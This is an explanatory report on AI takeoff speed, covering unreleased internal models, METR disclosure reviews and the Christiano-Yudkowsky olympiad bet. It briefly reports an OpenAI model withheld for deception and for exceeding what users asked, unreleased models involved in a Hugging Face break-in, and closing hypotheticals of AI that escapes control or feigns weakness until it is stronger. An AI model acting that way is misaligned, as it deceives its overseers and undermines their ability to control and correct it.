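
Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, but it was a smaller improvement than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic was therefore using a better model in its own work than any customer could use, even without any wish to hide progress.

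OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only that September, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company then confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

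These statements describe how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, so outsiders can't use them to place it on a capability curve. The next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2. Anyone who compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 may mistake two rounds of improvement for one large step.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, but the public can't tell from "far more powerful" whether the gap amounts to three months of progress or two years. Outsiders had already seen some of what these models could do. An unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis four days before the article, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results. Unreleased models were also behind a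 break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Mills also reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at the two companies. If so, not all of the suddenness came from secrecy. But shock is weak evidence of a break in the trend, because people can be shocked even by a result that fits a steep trend exactly.

### Smooth for the developer, sudden for everyone else

ChatGPT and R1 support the argument that many jumps are only apparent. The abilities already existed, mostly in public, so anyone could have followed their progress. The argument is much less comforting for models that companies never release, because outsiders can't prepare for an advance they don't know about, however gradually the developer reached it.

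Secrecy also weakens Christiano's argument that the best AI will arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs have already changed, because that requires people to use the weaker ones. If a company keeps five successive models to itself and then releases the sixth, nobody else will have had the chance to build defenses against the first five, write rules for them or learn how they fail.

The same delay also hides more as progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a model that stays internal for six months is 7 points ahead of the public frontier when it comes out. If the pace doubles, the gap grows to 14 points, and if it doubles again, to 28. AI that speeds up AI research could therefore leave the public further behind even if companies release models as promptly as before.

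Companies have kept most release delays short because they need revenue and a rival may release something similar first. But the more useful a model is for AI research, the more a company gains by using it internally, even without selling it. Mills reports that people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public. One option is to keep the models internal and sell narrower products based on them, which would give outsiders some of the benefits but only a partial view of what the models can do.

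Internal use can be dangerous too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A release date is therefore a poor deadline for governments' preparations, since a model may have caused harm before then.

### What disclosure could reveal

The most useful disclosure would be the date of first internal use and the scores on a fixed set of tests for every model that beats a company's previous best. Anyone could then plot the scores by internal date and see whether a public jump came from faster progress, a longer gap between releases, or a shorter delay than usual between internal use and release.

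A trial in early 2026 showed that companies will share such information with an outside group. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information on the pace of progress. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary, METR found none of the models significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of May 19. But Anthropic had not announced Mythos Preview when the trial began, so the same comparison might have had a different result in March.

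METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has since proposed a regular process in which developers would provide evidence about internal incidents, whether their agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up their progress. Evidence of this speedup would help most with hidden jumps.

Disclosure can still come late. Anthropic's August report assessed the models the company had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, but METR did not publish the review until November 5. The gap of almost four months from July 15 is long if progress doubles in speed within a year.

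Companies' public reports can also be too vague to be useful. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one indicator from the private version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said only that the speed-up was still below twofold. METR thought "about twofold" would have been more informative. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Companies also withhold details that could help rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

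Even a completely open company would have trouble measuring its newest models. Anthropic wrote in August that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, and few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Harder tests would help, but they would give little notice of a real level jump, because the developer itself may not know about one until training is well under way. If Anthropic had published everything it knew about Mythos Preview on the day staff began to use it, the public would have learned this six weeks earlier.

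## Whose predictions have done better since 2019?

When companies keep their best models private, outsiders can't always tell whether frontier capabilities have jumped, but they can still check what each side expected. Almost any surprise can seem to fit either view afterward. A fair comparison should therefore count only dated forecasts of specific events to which the two sides gave different odds, and very few forecasts qualify.

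The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome twice the probability a rival did scores one bit higher.

### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

The clearest case is a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. A gold medal usually takes five complete solutions, but in some years four are enough.

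The bet came out of an argument in November 2021. Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 surprised Hanson's followers. Christiano answered that AlphaGo and GPT-3 fit his expectations well, and that nobody could tell who had been wrong unless both men made predictions in advance. Yudkowsky found this hard, because he thought trends might continue or break and was seldom confident which. They eventually found a disagreement about automated theorem proving, where Yudkowsky suspected that one missing trick could bring rapid progress.

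Christiano first guessed that an AI gold medal was "significantly more than 5 years away". He then gave it about a 1 percent chance by 2024 and less than 4 percent by the end of 2025. A reader pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at about 8 percent by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%".

Christiano next looked through ten years of olympiad problems and considered how a very good theorem prover would have done. He thought a gold medal was unlikely in four of those years, difficult but possible in another four, and plausible in two. He raised his estimate of the chance that an AI would win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 to 8 percent, and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent.

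Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest problem. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky had given 16 percent as a minimum, so Christiano emailed him and then treated 16 percent as his exact figure. Yudkowsky never gave odds on the hardest problem.

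### From silver to gold

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

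By Christiano's rule, no AI solved the hardest problem before the bet ended. In 2024 the rule picked problem 3, a combinatorics problem that Google's systems did not solve, because problem 6 was an algebra problem. Google's systems did solve problem 6, which only five contestants managed. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model by the Chinese company RedNote got the first perfect score in July 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence, reports that several AI systems scored 42 points that year.

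### One bit

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so he earned one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84 percent. Christiano would need to win about eight similar bets to make up for this one.

The size of Yudkowsky's lead depends on details that have little to do with AI. Measured against Christiano's earlier estimate of 4 percent, it would have been two bits. Yudkowsky had also predicted that the ability would exist by the end of 2025, even if nobody used it in time for the contest. Christiano later said he might have given about 10 percent to a looser version of the bet, in which an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Against that figure, Yudkowsky's lead would be about 0.7 bits.

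Someone who had trusted the two men equally and took the score at face value would now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67 percent. One reader thought the bet should raise his credibility relative to Christiano's by a factor of only 1.05, which would give his view 51 percent. Christiano agreed that a small change was reasonable, since neither man had studied the subject carefully. Both had also considered a gold medal unlikely.

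Luck also helped the models win gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the coach of the US team. He gave the five problems that the models solved ratings from 5 to 25, and the sixth a rating of 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. The same models might have missed gold on a more typical set, which has two hard problems.

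The bet is an even weaker test of continuity. Christiano wrote in advance that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment. His main argument for smooth progress concerns fields where many people compete for a lot of money. Even so, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, or by somewhat less if the hardest problem remained unsolved. He argued for this large update on the grounds that a win would suggest that engineering effort matters more than steady scaling, but his reasons for caution seem stronger.

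### Was the path visible?

The silver-level result supports the continuity side because a weaker system publicly preceded the stronger ones. In 2022, Christiano said a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him and guessed the chance of one was about 20 percent. The best AI score then rose by one problem, or seven points, a year, from 28 to 35 to 42.

Epoch AI also found little new ability in the 2025 result. In 2024 Google's system had solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 a Google language model solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad. The main advance was reliability, since the models had one chance to submit each proof and made no serious errors. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that the result could have been predicted from METR's time horizons. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and by mid-2025 the best models had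 horizons of about that length.

But METR did not publish that trend until March 2025, so nobody could have used it in 2021. Forecasters also kept revising their predictions. In July 2021 their median date for an AI gold medal was 2043, and a year later it was 2029. It then moved to 2028 and 2026. The largest change, of 14 years, came before any AI had reached silver level. Shortly before the 2025 contest, a copy of the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* showed a 45 percent chance, and the result surprised many researchers inside OpenAI. The direction of progress was therefore much easier to see in 2024 than in 2021, but even then most people were unsure how fast it would be.

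One of Christiano's less famous guesses is more relevant to continuity than the bet. In 2021 he said that if an AI won gold, it would have only about a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky would say at least 50 percent, since Yudkowsky took more seriously the possibility that AI would jump past human level. The winning models solved five. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50 percent figure, Christiano would have won back about 0.7 bits.

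### What the two men said afterward

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had competed in the olympiad in 2008, and he blamed his very low early figures partly on a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most. A bet chosen that way is more likely than a random one to expose a mistake, so it exaggerates how much worse Christiano's forecasts are in general.

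Christiano thought his more detailed forecast had matched the 2024 result well. He had expected machines to solve geometry and some kinds of algebra long before unusual combinatorics problems, and he estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would happen to get an easy set of problems. The 2025 winners were language models that wrote ordinary proofs, but the problem they missed was in combinatorics, which fit his forecast.

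While conceding another mistake, Yudkowsky later pointed out that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him. The mistake was underestimating how long AI would take to get from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein, a difference he had long argued is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. He added that this had still taken about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history.

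### Wrong about speed or wrong about continuity

How smoothly AI advances and how fast it advances are separate questions. Christiano expected progress to be both smooth and fairly slow, which is partly why many people treated the bet as a contest between gradual and sudden progress. A forecaster who expects a smooth curve but draws it too flat or too steep is wrong about speed, and can usually correct the mistake with a year or two of new data. A forecaster is wrong about continuity if they expected an already clear trend to hold and it broke, or expected it to break and it held.

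Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report shows how far off a forecast of speed can be. It estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train an AI that could transform the economy, and Davidson later built on its approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, both forecasts came close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and efficiency actually grew by about 200 percent a year.

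If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, their assumption gives a 4.7-fold yearly increase in effective compute, but the actual increase is almost 11-fold. After five years, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 65. Both curves are smooth exponentials, so the error is not evidence for or against jumps in AI progress.

The error in forecasting the olympiad result was also mostly about speed, and nearly everyone made it. It may have been partly about continuity, because the winning systems were reasoning models, and earlier trends did not show the 2024 change in slope that came with them. Greenblatt, by contrast, had thought a leap plausible, but in his 2025 assessment he found only faster progress.

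### Other forecasts

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo was more modest in the podcast *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), saying he had gotten many things right and many wrong, but that the story held up overall.

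The story is good evidence that people could foresee much of what happened. It is less useful for comparing the two views, because it is a single story and nobody on the other side assigned probabilities to its events. Kokotajlo also expects a very fast takeoff, so his success in describing the years before takeoff doesn't show that it will be gradual.

*AI 2027*, from April 2025, made more measurable predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Counting every prediction separately gives a median of 84 percent, though the graders considered that a worse summary.

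The scenario did especially badly on how much AI was speeding up research. The AI Futures Project said its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it did not yet know about a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. But AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, one of the graders wrote on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in 2025. By November 2026 the comparison on research had reversed, and Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to the pace of progress, an important measure, five months ahead of the scenario. Both results could have occurred without a sudden jump in the level of AI capabilities.

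Cotra's forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance of doing each harder one. In mid-August she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest olympiad problem, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, though it had perhaps not written a publishable paper by itself. Nobody had reported an AI planning a wedding from start to finish.

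Her odds imply that about five of the ten tasks should be completed during the year. Three or four had been completed after seven months, only slightly ahead of an even pace. The count is too small to show much about overall speed, but it fits her impression that AI was furthest ahead of schedule in mathematics.

| Forecast | Result so far | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020): algorithms become 30% more efficient a year | About 200% a year | Speed, too slow |
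| Christiano (2021): 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Mostly speed, too slow |
| Yudkowsky (2021): 16% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | The same, but smaller |
| Christiano (2021): 4% chance that AI solves the hardest problem by 2025 | Solved in 2026 | None |
| Kokotajlo (2021): "What 2026 Looks Like" | Broadly right | No odds to score |
| *AI 2027* (2025): pace of progress in 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Speed, too fast |
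| Cotra (2026): ten tasks for 2026 | Three or four by mid-August | Speed, slightly too slow |

Neither side does much better than the other in the table. Most of the errors are about speed, with some predictions too fast and others too slow. The olympiad bet is the only entry for which Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave odds.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

In 2021, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "weirdly shallow" but gave no date or probability. The description may have been accurate for GPT-3. If he meant that language models would stay shallow, the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 count heavily against him. But training models to reason could be the intermediate step he had allowed for.

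In the same exchange, Yudkowsky also made the general claim that people can seldom rule out an advance in AI more than about two years ahead. He had once asked a group of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, choosing a test of common-sense language understanding, and AI passed it the year after the deadline. Christiano replied that how far ahead people can see depends on how long and reliable the trend is. Christiano's own first guess supports Yudkowsky's claim, since the gold medal he put "significantly more" than five years away arrived in less than four. But his mistake doesn't contradict his reply, because there was hardly any trend in theorem proving.

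Christiano expects AI to have large economic effects before it becomes superhuman. He also said in 2021 that AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad well before those effects, and it did. The growth in AI companies' revenue is consistent with his view, but Yudkowsky gave no odds on revenue, and high AI sales don't by themselves show that AI has transformed the economy.

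Yudkowsky tried to turn Christiano's view into specific predictions. He suggested that ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and companies spending $10 trillion to train a single model were both more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano expected neither before people had to confront the risk of losing control of AI. He was willing to bet on rapid economic growth but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

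The output-doubling test also remains open, because world output has not yet doubled in either four years or one. If AI develops as quickly as some forecasters now expect, there may be too little time left for the four-year doubling that Christiano predicts. If output grows 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. A participant in a later online discussion argued that, since the world is plainly not transformed yet, a takeoff within the next few years would be the kind that Christiano calls fast. His economic forecast would then have failed seriously, even if each new model were only slightly better than the one before.

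## How has the debate changed since 2020, and why does it persist?

Some of these forecasts are hard to score because people have changed what they are arguing about. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be both sudden and extremely fast. The AI Futures Project also predicts very fast progress, with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it bases this forecast mostly on extending trends.

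### Separating fast from sudden

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI self-improvement would almost certainly either peter out or explode, because a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

In 2020 Sammy Martin, who writes about AI safety, pointed out that this argument supports a fast, continuous takeoff just as well as a jump. It implies that progress would be very fast once AI reached human level, and Christiano agreed. A jump also requires self-improvement to suddenly become possible. Otherwise progress accelerates all the way to human level, as Christiano expects, and AI gets there sooner because it starts helping with research earlier.

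Martin was partly answering the philosopher William MacAskill, who had noticed that people used to fear a single AI rapidly becoming far more capable but now feared many slightly misaligned AIs slowly gaining power. MacAskill worried that people had kept their conclusion even though their reasons for it had changed. Martin replied that the old argument still shows why human-level AI would lead to very fast progress, while the newer arguments concern the years before it. That reply is right about speed but only partly answers MacAskill, because the two dangers require different defenses.

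Also in 2020, Kokotajlo criticized Christiano's output test in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cared most about when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thought this could easily happen before growth speeds up. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world output did not clearly accelerate until about 1850. The test could also mislead because an AGI that cost $10,000 per hour of thought might outmaneuver its opponents while remaining too expensive to transform the economy. Output could then still double in four years before it doubled in one.

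Kokotajlo preferred to judge a takeoff by conditions before that point of no return. He called it slower if smaller failures gave warning, AIs differed from one another, people were alarmed, several projects were near the lead, and the world had already become strange. These conditions are closer to what people care about than output is, but he admitted that they lack precise criteria, so it would be hard to settle a bet with them.

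### From analogies to models

The 2021 conversations turned to historical cases and bets. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, lists sessions on extrapolating trends, on why early prototypes should have little impact, and on whether gradualism can explain how much individual people differ. The conversations produced many examples but, apart from the olympiad bet, few tests.

Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) models the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, that increase takes about 3.8 years. If AI's help compresses two years of that growth into one, it takes 1.9 years.

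In his full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that the stretch from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them matters more to the dispute than the one Bostrom measured, from human level to superintelligence. But his model interpolates between 20 and 100 percent, so it assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute and can't show whether it will.

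In 2025, *AI 2027* described a very fast takeoff driven by automated research rather than by a single secret insight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that such a forecast may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. The report contrasts *AI 2027* with "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which it cites for the view that powerful technologies take decades to transform an economy.

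Sarma and colleagues also describe the view that shortages of hardware, data or ideas would delay superintelligence until at least a decade after AI can do all AI research. People who expect such shortages doubt that capability will take off rapidly at all, but people who expect the economy to change slowly can still expect rapid progress inside laboratories. Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer to each other than to either group, because both expect AI to transform the world quickly once it can do research well.

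### What the two sides still disagree about

People who compare AI with other technologies find that large jumps are rare, while those who compare it with human evolution find one enormous jump. Even the technological record doesn't give a single base rate. In 2021 one reader used AI Impacts' data to estimate that about 24 percent of technologies have a large discontinuity. Shah defended his much lower figure for AI, about 5 percent, by arguing that researchers had probably made the easy discoveries in AI's first 60 years, and that predicting a jump near human level is more specific than predicting a jump at some point.

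Bensinger would rather reason about how intelligence works. Kokotajlo, who leaned toward a fast takeoff, complained that both sides, himself included, had traded analogies and done too little modeling. A reply to him suggested that this happens because a detailed model needs many steps of background, and most readers lose interest before they reach any conclusion about AI. A good model of the mechanism should outweigh a base rate, but nobody has a tested model of general intelligence, so the base rate still deserves some weight.

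The two sides also disagree about whether general AI would be worth investing in before it is fully capable. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thousand years ago, humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth, so an investor who wanted speed would have bred better cheetahs or studied falcons and ignored human intelligence until very late. General AI could similarly look like a poor investment until shortly before it surpasses everything else. Christiano replied that humans are great at breeding animals, so the investor could have used human intelligence to breed faster cheetahs. Language models have so far fit Christiano's view better, because people found them useful despite their obvious gaps.

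People also disagree about what to plot. A critic of Martin's distinction imagined a program that gained total power within a millisecond, and asked what evidence could show whether its progress had been continuous. Martin answered that continuity means following existing trends, which makes the idea more useful for predicting the future than for describing the past. The horizontal axis matters too, because AlphaGo's jump looks smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against the date. Effort may be the better axis for a developer planning a training run, but a government needs to know the date.

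It is also unclear what either view rules out. In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view. An AI called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from about two hours of play, and by one estimate the earlier system MuZero would have needed four times as much to do as well. Christiano guessed that this kind of efficiency had doubled in the previous year and quadrupled in the year before, and he noted that few people worked on the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view had to "either defy or excuse" the result. Christiano said it was neither, since he expected such jumps perhaps 10 percent of the time.

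Yudkowsky and Christiano then looked for a prediction about machine translation that they disagreed on, and mostly failed to find one. Both thought that good translation by 2024 was likely and that it would earn little, perhaps because Google would give it away. Yudkowsky said that boring predictions were often good ones on his view too. He also found it hard to name an event that would test his view, because he considered the future mostly unpredictable. Christiano said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. Christiano's view therefore rules out more than Yudkowsky's, though people can still argue afterward about whether a field was crowded.

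### Five observations and two readings

| Observation | Continuity reading | Discontinuity reading | Did either side predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Loss falls smoothly over a huge range of scale, so developers can see progress coming | Loss is a poor guide to the skills that matter most | Neither gave figures beforehand |
| Emergent abilities | Strict scoring and luck explain many cases, and overall progress stays smooth | Some skills really do appear abruptly | Neither named the skills beforehand |
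| AlphaGo | Few people had worked on Go, so a well-funded laboratory could leap ahead | A new combination of ideas broke a 30-year trend | Neither; Yudkowsky said events from 2015 to 2020 went further in his direction than he had expected |
| Reasoning models | The jump was small, rivals soon caught up and a new steady trend followed | One method roughly doubled the pace without warning | Neither, though Yudkowsky gave better odds on the olympiad gold that followed |
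| The 2026 acceleration | AI helps research a little before it helps a lot | The feedback may be close to sustaining itself | Christiano expected it but gave no date; *AI 2027* put it about five months too late |

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explains why observations like these rarely change minds. He thinks people's expectations about continuity come less from particular facts about the world than from how they do mathematics, which a lifetime of technical reasoning has shaped. One more data point hardly changes such an expectation, and clever people can usually reinterpret it to fit what they already expect.

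Kulveit also thinks that someone who expects a sharp line between narrow and general AI tends to expect one between weak and dangerous AI, and another between clumsy and competent deception. Evidence about one of these lines then doesn't change their belief in the others. As an example of how little people change their views, he cites Christiano and Yudkowsky, who still disagreed widely in 2021 after years of discussion. A commenter doubted that the two had discussed takeoff between 2018 and 2021, which weakens the example.

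Some of this stubbornness is reasonable. Suppose one person gives continuity a 90 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, and then something happens that is twice as likely if progress is discontinuous as if it is continuous. If both update correctly, the first drops to 82 percent and the second to 5, so they still disagree almost as much as before. Moving the first person to 10 percent would take seven independent events of that strength. If each event favored discontinuity by a factor of only 1.05, as one reader thought the olympiad bet did, it would take about 90.

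*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in the broader debate about AI risk, using language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk seldom disagreed about current facts, but they differed over forecasts and over cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology but not on how fast capability will arrive or whether people could recover from failures. If the takeoff debate is similar, more measurements of today's models will help resolve it only when the two sides expect different results.

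### Can developers test safety methods on weaker systems first?

Continuity matters most in practice because it implies that there will be AI systems between today's and superhuman ones. Kulveit gives the example of an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers could test each version of a model for deception as it trains, catch the clumsy attempts, and learn which safety methods work before any AI can deceive people well. They could also use each generation of AI to help supervise the next. This wouldn't work across a large jump in capability because the supervisor would be too weak, so researchers who expect such a jump look for methods that work the first time.

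Some risks remain even if progress is smooth. One commenter on Kulveit's essay argued that even in a slow takeoff, there must be a first AI that could kill everyone if it escaped control. Its developers would have to train and test it where it had no opportunity to kill everyone, then deploy it where it had one. Good behavior from a slightly weaker earlier model would be limited evidence of safety, because that model never had the option. Kulveit warns that people could align every individual system and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

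*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs OpenAI's case for building AGI soon, though its two authors don't fully accept it. The argument is that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems and regulators can respond to real ones. Waiting could also create an "overhang", a stock of computing power that nobody has yet used for training, and capability could jump when someone used it. A pause might therefore give people more time before takeoff but make the takeoff itself faster.

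The case also assumed that coordination was easier in 2023, when the leading laboratories were few and all Western. That is less true now that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier. The proposal also depends on AI helping to make later AI safe, which works only if checking safety research is much easier than doing it. In *TASTE*, even experienced researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals was better, which gives some reason to doubt that it is.

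Critics replied that a company can choose only whether to move faster now, not whether takeoff will be slow, since the speed depends mostly on the technology. One commenter, who favored moving faster, imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and safety is hard, so accelerating cuts the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the second, overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. The average chance of survival is then 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends on survival being very unlikely in the first world even with caution. If caution gave a 50 percent chance there, its average would be higher, at 27.5 percent against 25.

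A continuous takeoff can also be too fast for testing to help. Suppose researchers need six months to study each model before they can use it to supervise the next. They can complete seven rounds if Davidson's gap takes 3.8 years to cross, but only three if it takes 1.9 years. A commenter on Kulveit's essay imagined a new algorithm that reaches a preschooler's level one day and superintelligence the next. Kulveit answered that developers who were watching could still stop it in between. Another commenter objected that the AI might pretend to level off near human ability until it was much stronger.

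Governments have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what would make them revise their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They also want monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend as well as extrapolate it, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.
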